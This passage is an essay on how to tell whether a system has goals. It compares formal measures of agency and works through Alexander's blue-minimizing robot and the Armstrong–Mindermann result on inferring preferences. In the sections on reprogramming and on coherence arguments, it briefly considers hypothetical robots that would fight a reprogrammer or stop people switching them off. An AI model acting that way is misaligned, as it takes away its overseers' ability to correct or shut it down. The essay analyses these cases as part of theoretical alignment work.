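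They discuss three examples based on Dennett's. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because Newton's laws already predict its parabola. If we said that it wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's colder than the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without looking ahead, is easier to describe as an agent. A mechanical description would consist mostly of a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

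### Weighing the descriptions

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. We give each hypothesis a *prior*, which is its weight before we have seen anything, and multiply it by its *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed behaviour if the hypothesis is true. Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices a prior of ½ each. If M_g is the average likelihood over all the agents they allow, weighted by their priors, and M_d is the same average for devices, then

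P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta.

A device senses only what is in the next cell in the direction of its last move (a wall, a balloon of a particular colour, or nothing) and remembers the direction of that move. This gives 6 × 4 = 24 situations, and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, ways to assign one move to each. Orseau and colleagues also allow devices that choose at random with fixed probabilities in each situation, and they average over all possible probabilities. As a result, each move starts with a probability of 1/4 in every situation and becomes more probable there each time the triangle makes it. If the triangle goes right every time it is in a particular situation, the probability that it goes right there rises from 1/4 to 2/5, then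 3/6, then 4/7.

An agent wants to reach one of the balloons, and each balloon has a prior of ¼. The agent makes a best move towards its balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Nobody knows ε, so Orseau and colleagues average over every value from 0 to 1. Suppose the triangle makes T moves, k of them are best moves for a particular balloon, and there is never a tie for the best move. The likelihood for that balloon is then

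(1/3)^(T−k) × 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)],

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of T. For ten perfect moves, this is 1/11.

Their results are below. The two middle columns give minus the natural logarithm of the likelihood, so a lower number means a better fit. The odds are calculated from the difference between the two numbers.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
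|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 300 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 900 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 100 billion to 1 for a device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
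| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

For the triangle that turned at walls, Orseau and colleagues also report a gap of 17.24 between the two kinds of description, although their own likelihoods differ by 25.46. With either number, a device is far more likely. They remark that people may be tempted to say that this triangle wants to avoid walls, but their method could not have selected avoiding walls as a goal because they allowed only the four balloons.

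The result for the triangle that changed direction depends heavily on this sort of choice. If we allow only agents that keep the same goal throughout, the agent figure is 92.14, and the odds are about a trillion to 1 in favor of a device. Orseau and colleagues got the result in the table from the same moves by also allowing agents that change their goal, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t.

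Neither class fits the random moves well. A device that makes each move with probability exactly ¼ would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.63, which is better than both figures in the table. Orseau and colleagues include this device in their average over devices but give it no special weight.

### Ten moves to the right

A smaller example of our own shows how the choice of devices can determine the result. An object moves ten cells to the right and stops at a wall. Our agent hypothesis is that it wants to be in the last cell before the wall. We assume it makes a best move with probability 0.9 and each of the other three moves with probability 1/30. Going right is the only best move each time, so the likelihood is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

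If the only alternative is a device that moves in a random direction, the likelihood for the device is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. With equal priors, the odds are 366,000 to 1 in favor of the agent. But a device could also follow the rule "always go right". If we give that device the same error rate as the agent, its likelihood is 0.35, the same as the agent's, and the odds are even.

We repeat the run, but after the fourth move we put a box directly in front of the object. The object goes up, right, right and down, then continues to the wall, for twelve moves in all. It could just as well have gone down at the box instead of up, and it could just as well have returned to its row later. We therefore halve the agent's 0.9 for each of those two moves, which gives the agent a likelihood of 0.9¹² / 4, or about 0.071. The device that always goes right would have had to make two errors,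 so its likelihood is 0.9¹⁰ × (1/30)², or about 0.0004.

We can also allow a device that goes right until it meets a box, then always goes up, right, right and down before continuing right. Its likelihood is 0.9¹², or about 0.28, which is four times the agent's.

| The only device we allow | Ten moves, clear floor | Twelve moves, round a box |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 366,000 to 1 for the agent | 1.2 million to 1 for the agent |
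| Always goes right | even | 182 to 1 for the agent |
| Goes right and steps round boxes | even | 4 to 1 for the device |

Inventing a device after watching the object may seem like cheating. The usual remedy is to give complicated hypotheses a lower prior, such as 2^−ℓ for a hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to write down. Odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the device that steps round boxes offset two extra bits, so it is more probable than the agent only if its description is less than two bits longer. The difference in length depends on the language we write in. If we also put down boxes of other shapes, the device would need a new rule for many of them, while the agent's description, "it wants to be in the last cell before the wall", would stay the same length.

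The full method of Orseau and colleagues gives another result for the ten moves on a clear floor. Suppose a red balloon is in the last cell, the other three balloons are behind the object in the same row, and the object starts facing right. The agents' average likelihood is almost exactly ¼ × 1/11, or 1/44. The devices' average is 1/880, so the odds are 20 to 1 in favor of an agent. "Always go right" does badly here because it gets no more weight than any other device, even though most of the others behave much less simply.

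### When someone has the program

Suppose the manufacturer now publishes the object's program, so that anyone can predict every move, including the errors. Orseau and colleagues hold that everything can be described both as a device and as an agent, so someone with the program needn't wonder which the object *really* is. It makes more sense to compare the lengths of the two descriptions, including what it takes to correct their mistakes, much as Dennett did with his frames of dots.

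If we already have the program, we might count its length as zero. Then no description of the object as an agent can be shorter, and everything with a known program is a device. This is Filan's objection about source code again, and this way of counting would make people devices to the Martians. Or we could count the program's full length whether or not anyone has read it, so that publishing it doesn't change how we classify the object.

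Under the second rule, the comparison still gives an answer, but the answer depends on how much behaviour we want to describe. Suppose a network plays Go using a million 16-bit numbers, so its full description takes 16 million bits. Suppose also that "it wants to win" is short, but we need two more bits to identify each move. The description as an agent is then shorter for up to about 8 million moves, or 80,000 games of a hundred moves each. Beyond that, the full list of numbers is shorter.

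This assumes that an agent's description doesn't have to include a program for working out good moves from the goal, which is how Orseau and colleagues treat agents. But a device can also contain a general planning program. They point out that if we ignore computing time, adding such a program turns any description of an agent into a description of a device that is longer by a fixed amount. If the planner takes 5,000 bits, an agent description can never be more than 5,000 bits shorter than the shortest device description, and in a language with a built-in planner it could hardly be shorter at all.

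They consider using a *speed prior*, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. This would penalise a device for the time it spends planning, but not an agent. Everything might then look like an agent, so they suggest also lowering the prior probability of goals, for example by using 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). This may produce more sensible results, but no fact about the system justifies doubling the exponent.

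*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes using the program directly instead of comparing predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't directly observe the state of the world. Given a machine and a POMDP, we can check whether the machine's states work as beliefs about the hidden state and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and the goal. The torch robot's flip program passes if the hidden state is the lamp, the lamp starts off, and the goal is to hold the torch only in the dark. Someone who has the program is in a good position to make this check, and being able to predict the machine perfectly doesn't count against describing it as an agent. But if the POMDP gives the same reward for everything, all actions are equally good, so every machine passes the part of the check about actions.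 We therefore still need to say which goals are worth considering.

### How hard a policy is to match

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, proposed a measure of agency that excludes goals invented to fit a system's behavior. Every policy, including the bottle cap's, is the best one for some goal of this kind. We could also make any policy the best one by attributing to the system the belief that doing anything else would lead to disaster. So Kosoy requires the goal and the beliefs to be much simpler than any policy that serves them as well as the system's own.

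Let U be a utility function and ζ a prior over environments, which plays the role of the system's beliefs. C measures complexity by combining the length of a program with the time and memory needed to prepare and run it. ζ₀ is a standard prior that favours simple environments, and D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far ζ departs from it. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are some U and ζ such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

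C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

Suppose the beliefs take 200 bits to describe, the goal takes 100, and the simplest policy that does as well as π takes 1,000. Then π has a g of at least 700. If we instead use a goal that rewards π for doing exactly what it does, the goal has to include a copy of π, so it takes about 1,000 bits and adds nothing to g. A reader objected that any policy can be rewritten as such a goal with very little added complexity. Kosoy replied that this is why those goals can't produce a high g, which requires a goal far simpler than the policy.

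Under this measure, ten moves to the right don't count as evidence that the object wants to be beside the wall, because "always go right" gets it there as well as any other policy and is about as simple as the goal. The measure therefore avoids the odd result of 20 to 1 odds that the object is an agent.

Kosoy first thought that program length alone couldn't measure complexity, because "the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is already a short description of a policy. She therefore included computing time. She later realised that a version with length alone also makes sense, because no program can compute its standard prior exactly. In that version, a policy with infinite g can't be computable either.

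She observed that this measure seems purely behavioural, since it depends only on the policy. The warehouse cart, for example, gets the same g whether it runs the search program or the subtraction program. Someone who knows the program can work out the policy from it, but nothing else about the program affects the score.

Her later theory treats agents as part of the physical world. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the measure applies to a program G:

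g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr_{π∼ξ}[L_pol(⌜G⌝, π, ζ) ≤ L_pol(⌜G⌝, G\*, ζ)].

Here G\* is the policy that G carries out, ⌜G⌝ is the program written out as data, and L_pol is the expected loss, which the agent should keep low. ξ is a way of drawing policies at random. If one in 1,024 policies drawn this way does at least as well as G\*, then g is 10 bits.

The program appears in the formula partly because a goal may refer to the agent that has it. "Maximise my own happiness" means something different for each agent, unlike "maximise Alice's happiness". We also use the program to work out what would happen under another policy. We count the agent's response to a history only if the program really ran at every earlier step of that history, so we need to know which computations take place in the physical world.

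For this purpose the theory has a *bridge transform*, which starts from joint beliefs about physics and program outputs. Roughly, a computation takes place to the extent that the physical world would look different if the computation's output were different. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a light is green with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The difference is 0.7, so the computation takes place with probability at least 0.7. The theory never rules out a higher probability, because a closer look at the world could always reveal more computations.

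Kosoy suggested that this dependence on the source code might be minor, since the code may only serve to locate the agent in the universe. But she also noticed that her theory departs further from behaviour, because an agent's policy covers the programs it runs on a computer as well as its outward actions. She compares these programs to the agent's conscious thoughts. For the agent to exist, its code must be running and the computations it seems to run must really take place, though she wasn't sure this was enough.

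Christiano's two programs, one that calculates its output and one that contains the same output as a lucky guess, would also differ under this theory. The second program would give the same answer even if that answer were wrong, so it never did the calculation. An engineer who knows only the policy couldn't tell the two programs apart.

### Changing what the actions do

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it isn't trying to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that Orseau and colleagues could mistake such a rock for an agent, because their method considers only what a system actually does. The paper adds that the behaviour of a system that makes only a single yes-or-no choice is too short to compress.

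By their definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock wouldn't change size in a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, and it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, 0.3. The test goes as follows:

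- Change the rule for placing the cheese, so that it is usually on the left, and let the mouse learn this over many trials. A mouse that wants the cheese will start choosing left.
- Change the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. It should reverse its choice again.
- Make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.
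- Make the mouse's choice have no effect on where it goes. It should stop responding to the placing of the cheese. If it still responds, it wasn't adapting for the sake of the consequences.

Moving the cheese during a single trial, when the mouse can't find out, doesn't count as a test. To distinguish this from a change the mouse can find out about, Kenton and colleagues give each variable in their causal model, such as the mouse's position, a *mechanism variable*. The mechanism variable determines how the original variable depends on the others. The tests change mechanism variables and check whether the mouse's decision rule changes in response.

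They prove that an algorithm based on such tests correctly identifies the decisions, the goals and which of them belong to the same agent. The proof relies on five assumptions, including that every agent makes the best possible choices after any change, and that only decisions adapt in this way. So the theorem gives a way to find ideal agents in a suitable model. It doesn't show that every real system that adapts is an agent, or that an imperfect agent will pass the tests.

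Under this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They treat AI systems trained by trial and error in the same way. Training would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally no longer adapts.

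An engineer who knows the source code can still apply this test by simulating the program with altered surroundings and checking whether its policy changes. The result doesn't depend on how easy it was to predict. But the engineer has to decide what counts as letting the program know about a change. Suppose somebody swaps the wires in the warehouse cart, so that "east" drives it west. If nobody alters the software, both programs send the cart the wrong way. If the engineer corrects the part of the search program that predicts where each move leads, that program finds a new route. The subtraction program has no such part, so the engineer would have to rewrite the calculation itself. Both changes overwrite some of the cart's memory, though we could call the first one giving the program information and the second one reprogramming it. Kenton and colleagues require changes that the agent's policy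 *can respond to*, but whether the policy of a program without sensors can respond to a change may be exactly what is in dispute.

In an introduction to the causal approach, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. One system may adapt faster or more effectively than another, or to a wider range of changes. They also accept that agency is relative to the variables in the model. Their example is Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he may have plenty in a model that includes his walks around the garden.

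### Whether a chosen standard rules out rigour

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices of this kind. They adopt a definition with four conditions and argue that each condition requires a choice that the system doesn't settle. They call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

- *An agent has a boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, we might count the stick as part of them or as part of their surroundings.
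- *It is the source of its actions.* A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of the movement. Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' own remark that finding an agent in a causal model is relative to the choice of variables.
- *It has a goal.* We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. We need some further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to say which goals are meaningful.
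- *It adapts to its inputs.* A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, which we could call adapting. But it always gives the same output for the same input, so we could also say that it never adapts.

The examples show that people have to make choices before they can apply these conditions. Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which doesn't follow. Whether to count Bohr's stick as part of the person depends on what we are trying to explain, and some answers are better than others. If the person is blind and uses the stick to find the kerb, leaving the stick out makes their movements harder to predict. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict and explain. They also say that their argument is purely philosophical so far, and that they haven't formally defined a frame or proved their main claim.

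Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion by arguing that it is hard to say what a goal is. One measure they criticize, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), requires us to build a causal model and pick out a decision and a possible target before calculating a score. They replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse will fall into whichever way it goes. A system scores zero for a goal it can't affect, but whether the mouse affects this one may depend on the model. We could treat going in from the left and going in from the right as different results that are equally good, or as the same result.

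They also doubt that a goal has to be entirely inside the system. A mouse might learn to look for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. If so, we might not be able to tell that its goal is cheese even from a complete record of its internal states, just as we couldn't tell from the coin machine's wiring which country's coins it was for. They suggest observing systems in realistic simulations with other agents instead of trying to measure goals. But an observer who reports that a simulated mouse *persists* still has to say what it persists in.

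Rajcic and Søgaard allow that measures of goal-directedness may still be useful if people state their assumptions. Such a measure can then be rigorous, since everyone who applies it to the same facts will get the same answer. Speed is rigorous in this sense, and not a matter of opinion, although it depends on a frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track.

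*Agents and Devices* also meets the requirement, because anyone who uses the same grid, goals, devices and priors will get the same odds. Abel and colleagues' frames don't meet it yet, because each frame includes a principle for deciding whether a system is *meaningfully* pursuing a goal, which is much of what we wanted to find out.

Agency has no exact conversion rule like the one physicists use to convert a speed from one frame to another, which lets them choose the train instead of the track without losing anything. Kosoy's first measure has a weaker equivalent, at least in the version that ignores computing time. Changing the programming language changes g by no more than a fixed amount, so a policy with a high enough score in one language also has a high score in the other. There is no such limit on how much the odds can change when someone adds a device to a short list. For the object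 that went round the box, adding one device changed the odds from 182 to 1 for an agent to 4 to 1 for a device.

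## A robot that shoots at blue things

So far the program has mostly been used to check conclusions people reached by watching a system. In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander (2011) starts with the program instead. He describes a robot whose code fits in a paragraph and argues that it has no goal, although anyone who watches it will think it has one.

The robot carries a camera and a laser on a turret. It moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera around and measures the red, green and blue in the picture. If the blue passes a threshold, it stops, fires at the part of the scene that looked blue, and moves on. Someone watching would say it wants to get rid of blue things. They might guess that surgeons use it to destroy cancer cells marked with blue dye, or that a security department built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms.

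### The hologram, the module and the lens

Alexander puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. Every time the robot enters the room, it fires through the hologram instead of at the projector. It would have to shoot the projector to reduce the amount of blue.

This alone doesn't show that the robot has no goal. A hunter who has never seen a decoy will shoot at a wooden duck, and we say he wants a duck and has made a mistake. The robot might likewise want less blue and believe its laser destroys whatever looks blue.

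To rule out ignorance as the reason the robot fires at a hologram, Alexander next adds a module with human-level intelligence. The module can't read the robot's program, so it learns about the robot only by watching what it does. It decides that it is on a mission to destroy blue things. We then teach the module exactly how a hologram projector works. The robot still fires at the hologram, because its program takes no input from the module.

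The hunter would stop shooting once he knew about the decoy. But the module may have no control over the robot. Although the machine contains the knowledge that the projector is the better target, this knowledge has no effect on the laser, so the robot can't be acting on it. That is a good reason to deny that the robot and its module together pursue the goal of reducing blue, but a weaker reason to deny that the original robot pursued it in ignorance of the better target.

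The last change is a lens that inverts colours, so yellow things look blue to the camera and blue things look yellow. The robot shoots at the person fitting the lens only if they are wearing blue. Afterwards it shoots yellow things and leaves blue ones alone. The module notices, and may wonder in horror why it can no longer bring itself to destroy blue objects.

With the lens on, the description "it wants fewer blue things in the world" predicts the wrong targets. Alexander compares switching to a more careful goal, such as minimising whatever looks blue to the present camera, except for holograms, to overfitting a curve by adding another bend for every point that doesn't fit. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The security department wanted to destroy blue uniforms, and he thinks that wish was lost as soon as a programmer turned it into code.

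Several readers looked for a more modest preference that would fit the robot's behaviour. One suggested that the robot prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting. Another pointed out that in front of a blue-tinted mirror the robot would shoot itself and lose its ability to shoot. This fits the suggested preference if the shot destroys the whole robot, since it then no longer sees blue. But if its camera is indestructible and its laser isn't, the robot will still fire at the mirror, and from then on it will see blue and be unable to shoot. Nor does the robot seem to prefer *trying* to shoot, since it would fire even if the shot was going to damage its program so that it never tried again. One reader was then inclined to agree that nobody can describe the robot's behaviour in terms of goals.

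### Control systems and resistance to reprogramming

Richard Kennaway, in a comment on Alexander's post, gave the best defence of the claim that the robot has a goal. He argued that "this is its program, so it doesn't really have a goal" is no better an argument than "it's made of atoms, so it doesn't really have a goal". On his view, a goal is a quantity that a control system keeps close to a set value. For the robot, the quantity is the number of blue objects, the set value is zero, and firing the laser reduces the difference. If some blue objects can withstand the laser, the robot will fail to control their number, but it is still a control system.

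Alexander answered that the program contains only a stimulus, seeing blue, and a response, firing, with nothing that corresponds to the number of blue objects. Kennaway replied that a thermostat on a workbench also seems to have only a stimulus and a response, because its switch opens and closes as someone warms and cools the sensor. In a room with a heater, the same thermostat keeps the temperature steady. The robot is a control system because it works in surroundings where shooting blue objects destroys them.

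Kennaway is right that having a program doesn't exclude having a goal, just as the Martians' physics doesn't exclude beliefs. But his defence makes the goal depend on more than the program. Someone who fitted the inverting lens at the factory would have built a controller of yellow objects from the same code. So if his defence is right, Ada, who holds that the algorithm fixes what a system believes, can't also hold that it fixes the system's goals.

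Alexander thought that having a goal required more than control in familiar surroundings. He imagined a Robot-1 that really has the goal of killing terrorists. If a hacker tried to reprogram it to make cars, Robot-1 would do anything it could to stop him, because more terrorists would survive if he succeeded. The blue-minimizing robot wouldn't use its laser on someone who was changing its program, and it wouldn't remove the lens even if it had an arm.

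Resistance of this kind would be good evidence of a goal, but it is a demanding test. To resist for the right reason, a system must represent its own program and work out what it would do with a different one. A chess program that evaluates only positions on the board will never defend itself against a programmer who wants to make it lose, yet it seems to be trying to win the game it is playing. People may even welcome a change in what they want. A smoker who wants cigarettes may still ask a doctor for a drug that takes away the craving.

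Resistance isn't sufficient either. We could add a second rule to the blue robot, "fire at anyone who touches the control panel". It would then defend its program, but only because we had given it one more behaviour to execute. To distinguish it from Robot-1, we would have to find out whether it resists *because* of what changing its program would lead to. The causal tests of agency check for this kind of dependence. The blue robot fails them because it would go on firing even if its laser turned grey things blue.

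Kennaway objected that Alexander's idea of a goal was too large and vague to start from. He thought people have many layers of control systems, with higher layers setting the targets of lower ones, so a person can abandon a method that has stopped working. The blue robot has a single layer and can't do this. On his account, the robot does have a goal, but people's goals are organised differently.

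Wei Dai, another commenter, showed that we can infer little about the robot's organisation from its behaviour. He imagined a second robot that behaves in the same way but chooses its actions by their consequences. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting at a blue cell will change its colour, and has a utility function that counts blue cells as bad. In the hologram room it too fires through the hologram every time, because its prediction never changes. So firing through the hologram doesn't show that a robot has no goal, since this robot has an explicit one.

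But Dai asked what the second robot "actually wants", given that the world isn't a flat grid of coloured cells. One reader answered that it wants to do whatever leaves the fewest blue cells *according to its model*, and that this rule probably doesn't match any coherent preference about the real world. Another pointed out that the robot could do equally well by altering its camera, unless its utility function also requires the grid to match reality. The second robot plans, and it would count as an optimiser if that means a system that searches, but we can't tell from its code what a blue cell stands for outside the grid.

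### A robot that just twitches

There is a way to find a utility function that always fits a system's behaviour. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* uses it to criticise a popular inference about advanced AI. The inference starts from *coherence arguments*, whose conclusion is that if you don't act as if you were maximising expected utility, some other strategy beats yours. For example, suppose a man will pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and another to swap cocoa for tea. After three swaps he has his tea back and is three pennies poorer. People conclude that a very capable system will avoid such losses, so it will maximise some utility function and therefore pursue goals.

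Shah denies the last step, because every policy maximises a utility function made to fit it, like the bottle cap's score of 1 for doing exactly what it does. For the blue robot, such a function gives a point for firing when the camera registers blue and a point for moving on when it doesn't. The robot still maximises this function when it meets the hologram, the lens or the mirror, because the function rewards it for doing what its program makes it do, not for any effect on blue objects.

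Shah's example is a robot that only twitches, which perfectly maximises a utility function of this kind. He agrees that a robot that wanted to twitch for as long as possible would be dangerous, since it would have a reason to protect its power supply and stop people from switching it off. The robot that only twitches will do neither. Both maximise a utility function, so we can't tell which sort of robot we have just by learning that it maximises one. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* applies the point to whole histories. Whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other.

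Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts this but argues that if it is a *good idea* for someone to model a system as a maximiser, the system's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to that person. Nobody has a reason to model the twitching robot this way, because they would have to know each twitch before they could write down the utility function that rewards it. Like Dennett's view, this argument depends on whether the description saves any work.

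Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah, but her argument is about how advanced AI will tend to develop. Even if she is right, pressure on future systems to become goal-directed wouldn't show that a particular robot has a goal now, or what that goal is.

### One policy, three sets of wishes

Shah's utility function fits the system's behavior because it was constructed to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't, in general, exclude such a function by choosing the simplest account of what a system wants and how it tries to get it. They were interested in AI systems that learn what people want from what people do. Most methods assume that people choose what is best for them apart from some random error, but people also make systematic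 errors, so these AI systems have to infer people's wishes and errors together.

They write a person's policy as

π = p(R).

R is a *reward function*, which gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. The *planner* p turns those rewards into actions and includes all of the person's rationality and bias. They assume that the learner knows the person's whole policy and surroundings, so it can predict everything the person will do and has nothing more to learn by watching. But it doesn't know how the policy splits into p and R.

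Suppose the blue robot has something blue in view and can either fire or hold its fire.

| Planner | Reward for firing | Reward for holding fire | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | fire |
| Picks the action with the lower reward | −1 | 0 | fire |
| Fires whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | fire |

In the first row, the robot likes firing at blue things and does what it likes. In the second, it hates firing at them and always does what it hates most. In the third, it doesn't care. We can extend each explanation to every situation the robot could meet, so no test with a hologram or lens will tell them apart. Any reward function fits any policy, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and carries out that policy.

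This matters to anyone who wants to help the robot. Suppose a helper must choose between firing and holding fire for the robot. One option is worth 1 to the robot and the other −1, but the helper doesn't know which is which. If the helper picks the wrong one, the loss is 2. Tossing a coin makes the expected loss 1 in both cases, and no other method guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann adopt a general theorem of this kind from Everitt and colleagues. The theorem is that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

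A natural response is that the second row is perverse and the third is lazy, and that a sensible prior would favor something simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy takes 10,000 bits, and writing "apply this planner to this reward function" takes 100 bits. Adding those 100 bits to a program for any pair that fits the policy produces the policy, so the pair's program must take at least 9,900 bits.

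We can build the three pairs in the table from the policy. For the first, we write "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else" and add a planner that picks the highest number. For the second, we add two minus signs. For the third, we write "do what the policy does" and add a reward of zero. If each of these takes another 100 bits, all three pairs come to about 10,100 bits, within 200 bits of the shortest possible pair. A simplicity prior can therefore do little to rule them out.

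The numbers depend on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which a single digit encodes the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as negating a reward function, have short programs. They admit that nobody has a full account of what makes a language reasonable.

They also conjecture that the intended pair is much longer than the minimum. They argue that the pair has to record how far a person goes wrong in every situation, and that people disagree about what counts as going wrong. In one experiment, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, participants disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a particular split contains information about whoever made it, as well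 as about the person's policy.

The minus signs are a problem even if this conjecture is false. Even if the intended pair is very short, putting a minus sign in front of both its reward function and its planner gives a pair that predicts the same actions and is hardly any longer. By this standard, the explanation that a woman loves her children and acts on it is hardly simpler than the explanation that she hates them and always acts against what she wants.

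Counting running time doesn't help much. The planner in the first row runs the policy once for each action to find the one that earns the point, but we can speed it up by adding a few lines that recognise this kind of reward function and run the policy just once. The planner in the third row doesn't use the rewards, so it takes no longer than the policy. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because we can use the first row in some situations and the third in the others.

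Kosoy's measure of agency avoids all three rows because it requires a goal much simpler than the policy and allows only maximisers as planners. Assuming that people are maximisers is too strong, since it implies that a student who starts every essay the night before wants to hand in bad essays. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they settle what counts as roughly rational and no observation supports them. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want.

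For the blue robot, most people would probably choose the third row, a planner that carries out its policy whatever the rewards are. This is what Alexander calls a behaviour-executor. Armstrong and Mindermann call the same kind of planner-reward pair degenerate when it describes a human being. The pair satisfies π = p(R) in both cases, so the difference must come from something else, and the obvious place to look is inside the robot and the human.

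### A variable called "goal"

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside seems to work. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one possible hand can beat it, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She decides to call. She may want his money and have judged by the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, and have judged by his confidence that he will win and be flattered. Here are two programs for her:

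- The *money program* estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5.
- The *love program* estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5.

Both programs call on this hand, but someone who reads them can see what Alice wants. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the labels in the programs are accurate. Nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain, and even a program's labels may be wrong.

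Armstrong had already raised this problem in *An algorithm with preferences* (2016), arguing that labelling a variable as the goal doesn't make it one. Suppose a programmer adds the line "GOAL = less blue" to the blue robot's code, and no other line uses it. If we change it to "GOAL = world peace", the robot will still fire at exactly the same things. In another robot, a variable called x17 holds the name of a colour. The program predicts how each action would affect the amount of that colour and picks the action that leaves the least. If we change x17 from "blue" to "yellow", the robot will pick the actions that leave the least yellow.

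The obvious reply is that x17 is a goal and GOAL isn't, because of what each variable does. A functionalist would identify any mental state by what it does, and Flint's idea of retargetability also picks out x17. The reply is a good one because an engineer can check it by changing each variable in turn, without relying on their names, and because it explains why we can learn more from source code than from a policy. It also excludes the perverse reading in the second row of the table: if a desire is whatever guides a system towards a result, x17 can't be a love of blue in a robot that always chooses badly. But this depends on a definition of desire, which is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said we would need.

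The causal role of a variable may still fit more than one account of what a system believes and wants. If we delete the names from the love program, it still computes a number from Bob's behaviour that is low when Bob is confident, and it calls when the number is low. We read the number as Alice's chance of winning, so she calls because she expects to lose. But it could also be the chance that Bob has a strong hand, as estimated by someone who thinks that confident players are bluffing. Then Alice calls because she expects to win, and she wants the money. The number has the same causes and effects inside the program on both readings, which differ only in that Alice's belief and desire change together.

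If the program learns, we can tell the readings apart. Suppose Bob keeps betting confidently and then showing strong hands. An estimate of Alice's chance of winning against a confident Bob should fall, while an estimate of the strength of his hand should rise. If the program never learns, there is no such change to observe, and we would have to look outside the code to find out who wrote the function and what they had noticed about confident players.

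Reprogramming raises a similar difficulty. A person's policy includes what they do after somebody drugs or manipulates them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we can describe such a person as rationally pursuing a new reward, or as having the old reward and a planner that someone else has taken over. If the hacker succeeds with Robot-1, we can say that it now wants to make cars, or that it still wants to kill terrorists but can no longer act on that desire. Causal role favours the first description if nothing in the new program depends on terrorists. If the old goal is still stored and still drives some of the planning, the engineer can trace how much, but has to decide how much influence the goal must have for the robot to count as still wanting to kill terrorists.

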